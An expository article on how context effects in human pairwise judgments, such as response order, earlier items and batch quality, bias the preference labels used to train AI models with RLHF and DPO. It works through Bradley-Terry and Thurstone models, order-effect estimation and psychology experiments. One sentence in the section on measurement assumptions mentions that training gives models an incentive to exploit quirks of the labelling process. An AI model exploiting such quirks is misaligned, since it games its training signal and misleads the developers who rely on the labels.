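# Context effects in pairwise human judgments and their imprint on aligned models

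## What a preference label is supposed to measure

Preference labels shape part of the behaviour of many AI models. A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a person, called an annotator, judged better. Developers collect thousands of these labels and tune the model to produce more of what annotators picked. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers use it when no program can check the answer, as with tone, tact or the quality of a poem.

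The procedure treats each choice as a measurement of the two responses. Psychologists have long known that such choices also depend on which option came first, what the person judged before, what other options were available, and how much the options differed in quality. A context effect is a change in the judgment of an unchanged item caused by how or when it appears, or what appears beside it. Context effects can leave an artifact in a set of labels, which is the part that comes from these circumstances rather than from the responses. If the artifact changes how a model trained on the labels behaves, that change is an imprint.

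### One label, from screen to model

In *Lecture 8* of a course on tuning language models, Lambert uses the prompt "Write me a short poem about an optimistic goldfish" and shows the answers of two commercial models from early 2025. Poem A describes, in tidy rhymed couplets, a fish who finds endless wonders in a small round bowl. Poem B is looser and is based on the old joke about a goldfish's three-second memory. Neither poem is correct or incorrect. Suppose an annotator sees A on the left and B on the right, and clicks A.

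Annotation interfaces often collect more than a binary choice. Lambert shows a five-point scale with "about the same" in the middle, and an eight-point scale from the work on early Claude models on which the annotator must lean one way. Most developers then discard the extra detail and keep only "chosen" and "rejected". This leaves a prompt, two responses and a binary label, the format described in *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), a paper on the mode in which ChatGPT occasionally shows a user two answers and asks for a pick. For training, the goldfish record contains only the prompt, poem A as winner and poem B as loser. It omits each poem's slot, which is the place a response occupies in the pair (left or right, first or second), and the twenty pairs the annotator judged before lunch.

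Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe the classic way to train a model on preference labels. They hired about 40 contractors to compare outputs and trained a reward model on the comparisons. A reward model is a language model whose last layer has been replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score of a response. They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy, the model that writes the responses, to get high scores, with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. If the reward model scores A-like poems above B-like ones, the tuned policy will write more couplets, possibly on subjects other than goldfish too.

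### Two noisy impressions

The statistics behind this are older than the electronic computer. In 1927 the psychologist Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*, started from the fact that a person who compares the same two things on two occasions may give two different answers. Thurstone's explanation was that an item does not produce a fixed impression. Its impression fluctuates around a typical value, and on each occasion the person chooses whichever item happens to make the larger impression. A choice that goes 50–50 over many trials points to two items with the same typical value; a lopsided choice points to a gap. In symbols,

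gap = z × √(a² + b² − 2cab)

Here a and b are the standard deviations of the two impressions, and c is the correlation between them. z is the share of choices converted into standard deviations of a normal curve, so an even split gives 0 and 73% gives about 0.62.

Context first enters the theory through the correlation c. An annotator in a generous mood sees more merit in both specimens, which makes c positive. Contrast pushes c in the negative direction, because one unusually fine specimen makes its neighbour look worse, and the scale then exaggerates the difference between them. Thurstone set c to zero for complicated material such as handwriting and children's drawings, conjecturing that contrast there is slight compared with lifted weights or shades of grey, but said that this still needed an experiment. Chatbot responses are complicated material too, so anyone who sets c to zero for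 them relies on the same conjecture.

There are also no correct answers to check the labels against, so the error goes undetected. Thurstone pointed out in *Three Psychophysical Laws* that the shares in the formula are shares of similar judgments, not of correct ones.

### The Bradley-Terry formula

Developers of AI models mostly use a close relative of Thurstone's law. The Bradley-Terry model gives each option one score, r, and sets the chance of choosing A over B to

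P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If poem A scores 2.3 and poem B scores 1.3, the gap is 1 and σ(1) is about 0.73, so A should get 73% of choices. Scores of 102.3 and 101.3 would give the same 73%, because only the difference matters. The gap is also the log-odds of choosing A, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's. Here, log(0.73 / 0.27) is about 1.

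If A beats B 73% of the time and B beats a third poem C 73% of the time, the model puts a gap of 1 between each pair. Gaps add up, so the gap between A and C must be 2, which means A must beat C 88% of the time.

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) traces the formula, which Bradley and Terry rediscovered in 1952, to Ernst Zermelo's 1928 work on chess. Hamilton, Tawn and Firth note that the model differs from Thurstone's only in the curve that converts the gap between two items' scores into the chance that one is preferred, and that the two models usually fit data almost equally well. The choice between them therefore matters far less than the assumptions they share.

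### The two losses

Training works by making a number, the loss, as small as possible. For one preference label the reward-model loss is

loss = −log σ( r(x, w) − r(x, l) )

where x is the prompt, w the response the annotator chose, l the one the annotator rejected, r(x, w) and r(x, l) the scores the reward model gives them, and log the natural logarithm. As the derivation by Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, makes plain, this is just the Bradley-Terry chance of the choice that the annotator made, with a logarithm and a minus sign. If A scores 1 above B, a click on A costs 0.31 and a click on B costs 1.31.

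Now let 100 annotators judge the two poems, and let 73 of them choose A. The average loss is lowest when σ of the gap equals 0.73, in other words at a gap of 1. The same holds for any share: the best-fitting gap is the log-odds of the labels as they came in, whatever produced them. If 5 of those 73 people clicked A because it was on the left, their clicks count towards the gap exactly as the other 68 do. (A pair with only one label cannot pin down a gap by itself. The reward model has to pool it with labels on similar responses.)

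Direct preference optimization, or DPO, skips the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that the policy's own probabilities can stand in for the scores:

loss = −log σ( β log[π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log[π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)] )

Here π(w|x) is the probability that the policy under training assigns to the chosen response given the prompt, and π₀(w|x) is the same probability under the reference policy, a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The developer picks β, a positive constant. The terms with l are the same quantities for the rejected response. Each β log[…] term acts as a score that is high if training has made the response much more likely.

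The constant β sets how much a given gap in the labels changes the policy's behaviour. In the ideal solution that Rafailov and colleagues derive, tuning multiplies the policy's odds of writing A rather than B by e^(gap/β). For a gap of 1, that factor is 2.7 at β = 1, 7.4 at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. Real training runs stop well short of the ideal solution, but a smaller β still lets the policy move further. Lambert's rule of thumb in *Lecture 6* is that a large β keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small one lets it move far and over-optimize. Reinforcement learning uses the same constant to weight the penalty for drift.

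Both losses depend only on the difference between the two responses, so two bad poems give as clear a label as two good ones. Lambert warns that DPO can lower the probability of the chosen response, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster.

### What has to hold for the label to be a measurement

Neither loss contains a term for the slot, the time of day, the previous pair or the rest of the batch. Omitting them is harmless only if none of them affects the label, which requires four assumptions.

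A preference label must not depend on where a response appears on the screen. If 73% of people choose poem A when it is on the left, 73% must choose it when it is on the right. Researchers have been wary of position effects from early on. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) shuffled the order of the samples when people compared finished models, and warned that training gives models an incentive to exploit quirks of the labelling process.

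Earlier items must not affect the label either. In the Bradley-Terry model, as Hamilton and colleagues describe it, comparisons are independent given the scores. Having just rejected five rhyming poems in a row should not change how an annotator judges the next pair.

Preference labels are also assumed to satisfy the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the odds between A and B stay the same whatever else is available. Hamilton and colleagues show that the Bradley-Terry formula follows from a version of this assumption, Luce's choice axiom. The assumption matters when annotators see more than two responses at once, as they did in Ouyang and colleagues' work. To save effort, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank between four and nine responses at once, then split each ranking into all its possible pairs, 6 from four responses and 36 from nine. The loss treated each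 pair as if the annotator had seen only those two responses.

Last, the spread of quality in the batch must not matter. A gap of 1 has to produce the same 73% in a batch of uniformly competent poems as in one that ranges from gibberish to brilliance. This requirement might fail if someone who has spent an hour reading gibberish then sees two competent poems as equals.

Lambert does not believe that people meet such conditions. Lambert's lecture on preference data describes preferences as dependent on context and framing, and as drifting even during labelling. Yet Lambert's book calls the Bradley-Terry form a useful approximation that often works well in practice. Both can be true if the violations are usually small, which has to be measured for each data set.

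### Random error and artifacts

Annotators disagree a good deal. Any two of Ouyang and colleagues' contractors gave the same answer 72.6% of the time, where coin-flipping would give 50%. (This is not the 73% of the goldfish example. If all pairs were equally hard and all annotators alike, 72.6% agreement would mean that each of them gives the majority answer about 84% of the time, a score gap of roughly 1.6.)

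Much of this is random error, which shrinks with more labels. If people like the two poems equally, the share of labels favoring A will typically be within about 5 percentage points of 50% with 100 labels, and within half a point with 10,000.

Collecting more labels in the same way does not remove an artifact. Suppose annotators like poems A and B equally, but A is always on the left, which adds 0.2 to its log-odds of being chosen. The expected share for A is then σ(0.2), or 55%. A sample of 100 labels is too small to distinguish this from chance. With 10,000 labels the estimate is precise but still close to 55%, so the developer becomes more confident in the wrong number. Only a change in how the labels are collected, such as putting A on the right half the time, can expose the error. Agreement between annotators does not rule it out, because people who share a lean towards the left slot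 will agree slightly more often for that reason.

Cai and Li model inattention as pulling a user's choices towards a coin toss. The user picks A with probability ½ + η(p − ½), where p is the probability for a fully attentive user and η, between 0 and 1, is the level of attention. At η = 0.5, the goldfish's 73% becomes 62%, and the fitted gap shrinks from 1 to 0.47. Collecting more labels will still show that A is ahead, but it will not recover the original size of the gap.

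All this assumes that a true share exists. Psychologists distinguish between retrieving an existing preference and constructing one on the spot out of whatever seems relevant. In his 1995 review *The Construction of Preference*, Slovic argues that people mostly construct their preferences when choices are complex or unfamiliar. The best-known evidence comes from gambles, including a study on the floor of a Las Vegas casino. One bet offered a very likely small win and the other an unlikely large one. People chose the two about equally often, but 87% of those who chose the safer bet reversed their order when asked for selling prices, putting a higher price on the riskier one.

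Few annotators arrive with a settled view on goldfish poetry, so they must form many of their preferences while labeling. The resulting labels can still be useful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) sort annotation responses by how much signal they carry. They accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and that training on it can be defensible. They object to variation that follows features the model should not learn, such as presentation order. This gives a workable definition of what a label should measure even where no settled preference exists. A developer can know that a poem's position on the screen should not affect the label without knowing what the annotator "really" thinks of the poem.

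### Four checks

Each of the four assumptions can be tested by keeping the two responses fixed, changing one circumstance, and checking whether the share choosing A shifts by more than random error would explain.

- Order: show the pair with A on the left and with A on the right.
- Carry-over, the influence of earlier items or answers in the session: show the pair after different preceding items.
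- Range: place the pair in a batch of similar quality and in a batch of widely varying quality.
- Comparison set, the options against which a person judges a response: ask about A and B alone, then with a third response in view, and compare the odds of A against B.

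## Measuring the effect of which response is shown first

The order check is the easiest of the four to run. Researchers randomly assign annotators to see response A either first or second, then compare how often each group chooses A.

### One pair in both orders

Suppose annotators choose response A 60% of the time when it comes first and 50% of the time when it comes second. Percentage points are a poor unit for this difference because the same order effect changes the percentage a lot when the responses are evenly matched and very little when annotators strongly prefer one. It makes sense to use log-odds instead, since the training losses also use them.

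Davidson and Beaver did so in 1977 by adding one number to the Bradley-Terry model. Butler and Whelan (2000), in *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model*, write the result as

P(first beats second) = γπ₁ / (γπ₁ + π₂)

where π₁ and π₂ are the strengths of the responses in the first and second slots and γ is the advantage of coming first. (In sport, γ is home advantage.) A strength is e raised to the power of the score r, so in log-odds the formula becomes a sum:

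log-odds of choosing the first response = r₁ − r₂ + g, where g = log γ

The log-odds of choosing A are the quality gap plus the order effect g when A is shown first, and the gap minus g when A is shown second. A's 60% share when shown first has log-odds of 0.405, and its 50% share when shown second has log-odds of 0. Half the difference between these is g, 0.203, and half their sum is the quality gap, also 0.203. The two values match only because one of the shares is exactly 50%. Without the order effect, the chance of choosing A would be σ(0.203), or about 55%. The first slot multiplies a response's odds by γ = exp(0.203), or about 1.22.

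A developer who had always put A first would have fitted a gap of 0.405, twice the order-free value.

A plain average of 60% and 50% also gives 55%, but this method is inaccurate when annotators strongly prefer one response. If they choose A 95% of the time when it is first and 80% when it is second, the plain average is 87.5%, while the chance of choosing A with the order effect removed is 89.7%.

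Estimating the order effect takes a fair number of labels. With 100 annotators in each order, the 95% confidence interval for the effect in the 60–50 case runs from about −0.08 to 0.48, which includes zero. With 1,000 in each order, it runs from 0.11 to 0.29. Some papers apply γ to the second item, so a value above 1 means the second item has the advantage. Stating the direction in words is safer.

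### Many pairs, two labels each

Few developers will buy 2,000 labels for one pair of poems. It is cheaper to have annotators judge many pairs twice, once in each order, with enough other work in between for them to forget. Each annotator then does one of four things with a pair: chooses A both times, chooses B both times, takes the first slot both times, or takes the second slot both times. Only the last two outcomes carry information about the slot, and their counts give the order effect directly:

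g = ½ log(first slot both times / second slot both times)

The quality gap, d, cancels out of this formula, so easy and hard pairs can be counted together. The chance of choosing the first slot both times is σ(g + d) × σ(g − d), and the chance of choosing the second slot both times is σ(−g − d) × σ(−g + d). Since σ(t) / σ(−t) = eᵗ, the ratio of the two is e²ᵍ. In 1,000 pairs like the example, annotators would choose the first slot both times in 1,000 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 300 pairs and the second slot both times in 1,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 200. Half the natural logarithm of 300/200 is 0.203, as before.

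The formula assumes that the two answers are independent. An annotator who remembers the pair and repeats the earlier answer adds nothing to either count, so the main effect of remembering is that the money spent on the second answer is wasted.

The raw share of first-slot choices is less useful, even when each pair appears equally often in both orders, because it also depends on how hard the choices are. With an order effect of 0.2, annotators choose the first slot 55% of the time if the pairs are evenly matched, but only 52% of the time if every pair has a gap of 2.

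If every annotator chooses A in one of the orders, the log-odds for that pair are infinite and ordinary fitting software may not converge. Butler and Whelan give a procedure for finding such cases. If annotators may declare a tie, the simple fix is to count it as half a win for each response. Butler and Whelan accept this for estimating strengths, but it breaks the model's assumptions about probabilities. They also describe an alternative, proposed by Davidson in 1970, which adds a parameter for the tendency to tie and doesn't change the odds among the decided choices.

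### Why one constant may not be enough

Using a single g means assuming that the first slot helps every response by the same factor. Butler and Whelan show how to drop this assumption by treating "A in the first slot" and "A in the second slot" as two separate competitors, each with its own strength. This doubles the number of strengths to estimate. They remark that a single g is often consistent with the data, though sometimes only because there are too few data to show otherwise.

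Older psychology research gives a specific reason to expect presentation order to bias comparisons. In 1860 Gustav Fechner, the founder of psychophysics (the study of how sensations relate to physical stimuli), noticed that people comparing two physically equal stimuli systematically judge one to be greater. He called this a time-order error when the stimuli came one after the other and a space-order error when they were side by side. Researchers have since found time-order errors for weight, loudness, length and duration, and the direction of the error often depends on how heavy or loud the pair is.

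Preferences also depend on presentation order. In 1967 Koh had one group of listeners rate recorded excerpts of singing and piano music for pleasantness. Koh then played pairs with equal ratings to another group, leaving about six seconds between the excerpts. These listeners tended to prefer the second excerpt when both were pleasant and the first when both were unpleasant.

No single value of g can reproduce this, because it would have to favour the second slot for good music and the first slot for bad. The Bradley-Terry model cannot distinguish the two situations, because it uses only the difference between the scores.

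### The sensation-weighting model

Hellström, in *Time-Order Effects for Aesthetic Preference*, explains Koh's result with a model of how people compare things. In the sensation-weighting model, nobody compares two raw impressions. Each impression is blended with a reference level, a general sense of what such items are like, which fills in for information that is missing or noisy. The memory of the item that came first has usually faded more, so the reference level contributes more to it. In symbols,

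difference = k × { [w₁v₁ + (1 − w₁)m] − [w₂v₂ + (1 − w₂)m] }

Here v₁ and v₂ are the values of the two items to this person, m is the reference level, w₁ and w₂ are the weights the items themselves receive, and k is a scale constant. A positive difference means that the person prefers the first item. If both items have the same value v, most of this cancels:

difference = k(w₁ − w₂)(v − m)

When the second item gets more weight, w₁ − w₂ is negative, which produces Koh's pattern. Two items above the reference level give a negative difference, so the person prefers the second, while two items below it give a positive difference, so the person prefers the first.

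Suppose the reference level is 0, the weights are 0.6 for the first excerpt and 0.8 for the second, and k = 1. Two good excerpts worth 3 each leave impressions of 1.8 and 2.4, so the second wins. If both are bad and worth −3, the impressions are −1.8 and −2.4, and the first wins because it is remembered as less bad. Order can also make the better excerpt lose. If the first is worth 3.5 and the second 3, the impressions are 2.1 and 2.4.

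A little algebra puts the model in a form that someone fitting preference labels can use:

difference = k × (average weight) × (v₁ − v₂) + k(w₁ − w₂) × (average value − m)

The first term is an ordinary comparison of the two items, and the second is an order effect whose size depends on the pair's overall quality. Later versions of the model also add a constant for any fixed bias towards one answer, which plays the same role as Davidson and Beaver's g.

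### Jingles and colour patterns

Hellström tested the model on 32 people who compared colour patterns and 30 who compared jingles. The patterns were rectangles divided into four blocks of two alternating colours. Each appeared for a tenth of a second, and the gap before the next one ranged from 0.1 to 2.7 seconds. The jingles had seven notes and lasted 1.4 seconds, with gaps of 0.5 to 4 seconds. Each experiment had five items, and each person judged all 20 ordered pairs at four different gaps. Participants could answer "first", "second" or "cannot decide".

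Hellström estimated how much each person liked each item by counting choices, then used regression to find how strongly the values of the first and second items influenced the answer. The second item's value had more influence in both experiments (p = 0.021 for patterns and p = 0.010 for jingles). Averaged over all pairs, the lean towards the second item was too small to distinguish from chance in either experiment.

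Larger experiments with the same kinds of item confirmed this. 80 people comparing jingles gave the first a weight of 4.20 and the second 5.80, where 5 each would mean equal influence. Another 79 people comparing patterns gave weights of 4.68 and 5.32. Both differences were far larger than chance would explain, and in both experiments people tended to prefer the second of two attractive items and the first of two unattractive ones. Over all pairs, however, the preference for either position was at most about one percentage point, so anyone who fitted only a single order constant would have concluded that order made no difference.

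The same could happen with preference labels. Imagine a batch in which half the pairs contain two good responses and annotators choose the second 55% of the time, while the other half contain two bad responses and annotators choose the first 55% of the time. The overall slot rate is exactly 50%. A reasonable check is to add a term for the level of the pair:

log-odds of choosing the first response = r₁ − r₂ + g + hL

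L is the average quality of the two responses relative to the batch average, and h is the change in the order effect per unit of L. If raters give more weight to the second response, h should be negative. Preference labels reflect only differences between responses to the same prompt, so L has to come from separate ratings on an absolute scale.

A Bradley-Terry model whose order parameter changes with the level of the pair fits people's answers almost as well as the sensation-weighting model. In the larger pattern experiment, it explained 64.9% of the variation in answers, compared with 67.5% for the sensation-weighting model. For jingles, the figures were 53.5% and 54.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

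The jingle results are a reason to test for the effect in preference labels, but they don't show that it occurs there. When 82 people saw the same colour patterns side by side instead of in succession, the left and right weights were nearly equal, at 4.93 and 5.07, and the order effect did not change reliably with quality. Two chatbot responses are usually shown side by side too, but long texts can't be taken in at a glance, so an annotator reads one and then the other, and can look back. The task is therefore somewhere between the two experimental set-ups.

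Wording may matter as much as layout. Hellström describes a 1995 study by Wänke, Schwarz and Noelle-Neumann in which university students compared tennis with soccer. When the question named tennis first, 35% found tennis more exciting. When it named soccer first, 77% did. Hellström suggests that the item named second gets more weight, as with the jingles. Wänke proposes that people asked to "compare X to Y" list the features of X and look for them in Y, so the features of X guide the comparison. A later experiment with 168 students supports Wänke's view for printed words. The left and right options had equal influence when they were at the edges of the page and the answers made neither one the subject. An annotation form that asks "Is response 1 better than response 2?" could therefore create an order effect that "Which response is better?" would avoid. Swapping the responses without changing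 the question measures the effects of position and wording together.

### Perception or guessing

Some researchers doubt that order changes the comparison itself. A simpler explanation is response bias, in which people who cannot tell which item is greater must guess, and they favour one answer. *A model for the time-order error in contrast discrimination* (2011) derives order effects from a combination of this bias, temporary desensitization of the senses and intervals that are too short, while keeping a single underlying mechanism of comparison.

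Hellström's reply to the response-bias explanation begins with experiments from the 1970s. If the error came only from a bias towards one answer, changing the question should change the error. Researchers asked some participants whether the second stimulus was greater or less than the first, and others whether the first was greater or less than the second, but the error hardly changed. A fixed bias also does not easily explain why the favoured position switches when the items are unattractive rather than attractive. In the larger jingle and pattern experiments, adding a constant for response bias did not improve the fit.

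In a more recent experiment on judging durations, earlier blocks of trials each used one standard duration, and a later block mixed two. The mixing was expected to shift the reference level and with it the time-order error, and it did. This means that an order effect measured in preference labels for one batch of responses may not carry over to a batch of different quality.

Hellström does not deny that guessing plays a part, and tired, paid annotators have good reason to guess when labeling preferences. The two explanations make different predictions about which labels a response's position can change, and that matters more here than which explanation is right about loudness.

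### Slot rates in AI preference data

The most useful public figures come from *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), a data set for training reward models. Three to five annotators saw each prompt with two responses. They rated each response from 1 to 5 on several qualities, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. They could not declare a tie, but they could reject both responses as invalid. Wang and colleagues averaged the three most similar answers for each pair and rounded the result.

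Response 2 won 41.6% of the tasks and Response 1 won 36.5%, while the ratings for the rest averaged zero. Response 2 therefore won 53.3% of the decided tasks, or log-odds of 0.13. Weak preferences account for 3.7 of the 5.1 percentage points between the two, since Response 2 was "slightly better" in 18.5% of tasks and Response 1 in 14.8%.

Wang and colleagues offer two explanations. Annotators may favour the response they read last, or stronger models may have written more of the second responses. The separate helpfulness ratings also favour Response 2, which is ahead in 39.3% of tasks, while Response 1 is ahead in 33.9%. Better second responses could explain this, but so could an order effect, because annotators gave the ratings with both responses in front of them. Only repeating the comparisons with the order swapped could distinguish the two explanations. If the second responses happened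 to be worse, the true order effect would be larger than the 5.1-point gap. Wang and colleagues consider the gap small compared with the order effects of AI models used as judges.

In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators*, Koo, Lee and colleagues (2023) tested for order effects in 75 people recruited on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. They divided the workers into groups of three and gave each group 15 pairs of chatbot answers to one question. Each worker saw every pair in both orders, making 30 choices in total. They counted how often a worker chose the first answer shown both times, and how often the second, and reported the higher of the two rates, which was 20% of pairs.

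When people judge each pair in both orders, choosing a particular slot both times in 20% of pairs doesn't by itself show an order effect. A person choosing at random would take the first slot both times in 25% of pairs and the second slot both times in another 25%. Someone who picks their preferred response 72% of the time, regardless of position, would take each slot both times in 0.72 × 0.28, or 20%, of pairs. The order effect depends on the ratio between the two rates. If the higher rate is 20%, the order effect is zero when the lower rate is also 20%, and 0.14 when the lower rate is 15%.

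Large public collections of votes record which side won, so they could supply much better estimates. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes a ranking of chatbots built from users' votes between two responses, with buttons for left, right, both good and both bad. Its statistical model includes a constant that can account for a preference for one side, but Scale AI publishes neither the value of that constant, which would take only a line to report, nor each side's win rate.

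### When the slot breaks a tie and when it overturns a preference

Position bias can affect a label in two ways. An annotator who sees no difference between two responses may click the left one to get on with the job, adding an arbitrary label where there was no preference. Or an annotator who would otherwise choose A may choose B because of its position, so the label contradicts a real preference. Both effects can produce the same result when measured by how often annotators choose each position.

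White and Peek (2025) found what looks like tie-breaking in *The Hubble Image Similarity Project*. They paid 30 people near Baltimore to judge which Hubble images resembled a reference image, and analysed nearly 850,000 comparisons. Software placed the candidates on the page at random, yet reviewers favoured those nearest the reference image. This preference grew from one phase of the project to the next, as the candidates became more alike, and was clearest when reviewers had to pick one of three very similar images. White and Peek suspect that reviewers chose by position when no candidate seemed better than another.

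Some of their pages had a known answer, because the reference image itself was among the candidates, often rotated. Reviewers found it 96.3% of the time in the first phase and 84.7% in the last, and their accuracy also varied with where on the page it was. So position did cost correct answers. This is still compatible with tie-breaking, since a reviewer who fails to recognise a rotated galaxy has no reason to prefer it. What counts as a tie depends on what the person noticed, and a careless annotator will have more ties than a careful one. (The task was also to judge similarity among several images, so the size of the effect says little about pairs of responses.)

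A third possibility is that a few people ignore the responses. Xu, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Parsimonious Mixed-Effects HodgeRank for Crowdsourced Preference Aggregation*, collected 52,043 comparisons of image quality from 342 people. For one set of images, the most extreme annotators clicked left 96 times out of 96 and 90 times out of 90, because the left button was selected by default. Xu and colleagues distinguish such people from those who click one side only when they are tired or a pair is confusing, and who are much harder to spot by eye. Their model gives each annotator a separate order parameter, which can also be used to correct labels after collection.

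Repeating the swap on pairs with different quality gaps can distinguish these habits. Consider three hypothetical groups of annotators who, for a pair of equal quality, all choose A 55% of the time when it is first and 45% when it is second. In the first group, people default to the first response only when they see no difference, which happens in 10% of judgments on even pairs and 1% on clear ones. In the second, being shown first adds 0.2 to a response's log-odds of being chosen, for every annotator and every pair. In the third, one person in ten always chooses the first response and the rest are unaffected by order. All three groups then judge a clear pair, in which A would win 90% of the time if order had no effect.

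| Habit | Share choosing A on the clear pair, first / second | Order effect on the even pair | Order effect on the clear pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot only breaks ties | 90.1% / 89.1% | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Same push on every pair | 91.7% / 88.0% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| One in ten always clicks first | 91.0% / 81.0% | 0.20 | 0.43 |

As one response becomes more clearly better than the other, the order effect, measured in log-odds, can fall towards zero, stay the same or rise. The difference in percentage points is easier to misread because it shrinks from 10 on close pairs to under 4 on clear ones even when the shift in log-odds is the same for everyone. A smaller percentage-point difference on clear pairs is therefore not enough to show that order matters only when the responses are about equally good.

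Real annotators will be a mixture, so it is worth first removing those who always click the same slot. Someone who does so in 20 swapped pairs in a row is easy to find. The remaining comparison, on clear pairs, needs more labels than the one on even pairs, because nearly everyone agrees about clear pairs and only the exceptions are informative. At a 90% win rate, 2,000 labels in each order, pooled over many pairs, give a margin of error of about 0.10, which is just enough to distinguish 0.05 from 0.20.

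The quality gap between two responses must be measured independently of the labels being tested. The annotators' own "slightly better" judgments, where most of the position bias in HelpSteer2-Preference appears, don't meet this requirement. An annotator whom the display order has pushed from A to a faint preference for B will also answer "slightly better", so that category includes reversed preferences as well as broken ties. It is safer to use ratings from other people who saw each response alone, or pairs in which one response has a deliberate flaw, such as a wrong date, which work like the known answers in the Hubble project.

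For public votes between chatbots, the difference in strength between the two models is a rough substitute for the difference in quality between their answers. Liu (2026) used it to study formatting in a public set of 140,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare anonymous models. Liu split the contests by whether the models' overall win rates were within five percentage points of each other, then tested how well features such as length and bullet points predicted the winner in each group. The same split would work with the order of the responses as the predictor. It is coarse because a strong model sometimes writes the worse answer, so some pairs classed as clear would actually be close. An order effect that mainly decides close pairs would therefore look more uniform across all pairs than it is.

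## Checking for carry-over from earlier comparisons

Swapping the slots doesn't remove the influence of what the annotator has just read. If a superb sonnet comes right before the goldfish poem, the goldfish poem may seem worse than it would have on its own (contrast, a shift away from the previous item) or better (assimilation, a shift toward it). Vision researchers call any such influence serial dependence, and they call assimilation positive serial dependence.

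Both words describe the direction of the effect but not its cause. The sonnet itself could shift the next judgment, and so could the high mark the annotator gave it. Good items usually get high marks, so separating the two influences takes some statistics.

### The previous item and the previous answer

Huang, He and colleagues (2018), in *Sequential biases on subjective judgments*, used a regression that psychophysicists developed in the 1970s:

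R(t) = b₀ + b₁S(t) + b₂R(t−1) + b₃S(t−1) + error

R(t) is the person's rating of the current item, and S(t) is the item's value, measured here by its average rating from other people. R(t−1) and S(t−1) are the same quantities for the previous item. A positive b₂ means that ratings drift toward the previous rating, and a negative b₃ means that they move away from the previous item's value.

In the first experiment, 25 students rated 80 faces twice on a scale from 1 to 8. The standardised coefficient for the previous answer (b₂) averaged 0.21 and was positive for 24 of the 25 students. The standardised coefficient for the previous face (b₃) averaged −0.11 and was negative for all of them. Another 28 students rated ringtones, with similar results (b₂ averaged 0.17 and b₃ averaged −0.09).

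So assimilation and contrast seem to occur together, and in the face experiment they almost cancel out. In unstandardised units, a face that is one point more attractive raises the student's rating of it by about 1.09 points. That higher rating raises the next one by 1.09 × 0.213, or 0.23 points, while the face itself lowers the next rating by 0.23. Anyone who checked only whether ratings rose or fell after an attractive face would have missed both effects.

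Slow drift in a student's generosity over the session could also produce this pattern, even if earlier faces and answers had no influence. When the previous answer is higher than the face deserved, it suggests the student is in a generous spell, so the next answer is likely to be high too. The regression captures this excess by adding an amount for the previous answer and subtracting a matching amount for the previous face. These two terms look like assimilation and contrast that cancel each other, although neither has happened.

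If items appear in random order, the previous item can't be related to the annotator's mood. A regression that leaves out the previous answer, R(t−1), therefore gives a trustworthy estimate of the previous item's total effect, including any effect it has through that answer. The effect of the previous answer itself is harder to estimate because experimenters can't assign answers at random.

### Experiments that change what came before

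Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, controlled the previous item directly. Sixteen students rated artistic photographs in sequences of two. Other people had liked or disliked the first photograph and had rated the second as neutral. Each neutral photograph appeared once after a liked photograph and once after a disliked one, and the students rated it 0.14 standard deviations higher after the liked one. With faces, the difference was 0.23 standard deviations. When another group could only answer "prefer" or "do not prefer", 51% preferred the neutral photograph after a liked one and 49% after a disliked one, a difference of 0.08 in log-odds.

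Ratings of paintings shifted in the same direction. Kim, Burr and Alais (2019), in *Attraction to the recent past in aesthetic judgments*, showed each participant 40 paintings 20 times each in random order. A painting got higher ratings when the one before it was more attractive, whether people saw each painting for a second or a quarter of a second. The study had 24 participants, according to the University of Sydney's *beauty in the biased eye of the beholder* (2019), so the result rests on about 19,000 ratings from a small group.

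Two German experiments found the opposite effect, contrast. In *Beauty in abstract paintings* (Mallon, Redies and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2014), 42 people looked at the 15 abstract paintings that people with similar taste had found most beautiful, three times each, for over two minutes in total. They then rated 60 middling paintings, seeing two of the beautiful ones again before each. In another block they did the same with the 15 least beautiful. On a scale from 1 (most beautiful) to 4 (least), the middling paintings averaged 2.84 after the beautiful ones and 2.68 after the least beautiful, a contrast of 0.16 of a point. *Face Attractiveness versus Artistic Beauty in Art Portraits* (Schulz and Hayn-Leichsenring, 2017) used much the same method and found contrast of 0.069 for the sitter's attractiveness and 0.049 for the portrait's beauty, on a scale from 0 to 1.

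### Which direction to expect

The most obvious difference between these experiments is the amount of exposure. People who see and rate one item before the next tend to assimilate, rating the next item closer to the one before. Ratings showed contrast when people had spent minutes looking at excellent or poor examples without rating them. *Disambiguating serial effects of multiple timescales* (Gekas, McDermott and Mamassian, 2019) discusses a proposal that would fit both results, in which earlier items push perception away but pull the later decision toward them, more strongly after a longer delay. But Mallon and colleagues point out that their participants may have raised or lowered their standard for "beautiful" without any change in what they saw.

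Carry-over also depends on how similar consecutive items are. In Kramer, Jones and Sharma's *Sequential Effects in Judgements of Attractiveness* (2013), 34 students rated 200 faces one at a time. Each rating correlated with the one before it at 0.22 if the two faces were of the same sex and 0.11 if they were not. Ratings from two or three faces back had almost no influence, which suggests that slow drift isn't the whole explanation. Kim and colleagues also found that ratings of paintings were drawn most strongly toward the previous rating when the two paintings were similarly attractive.

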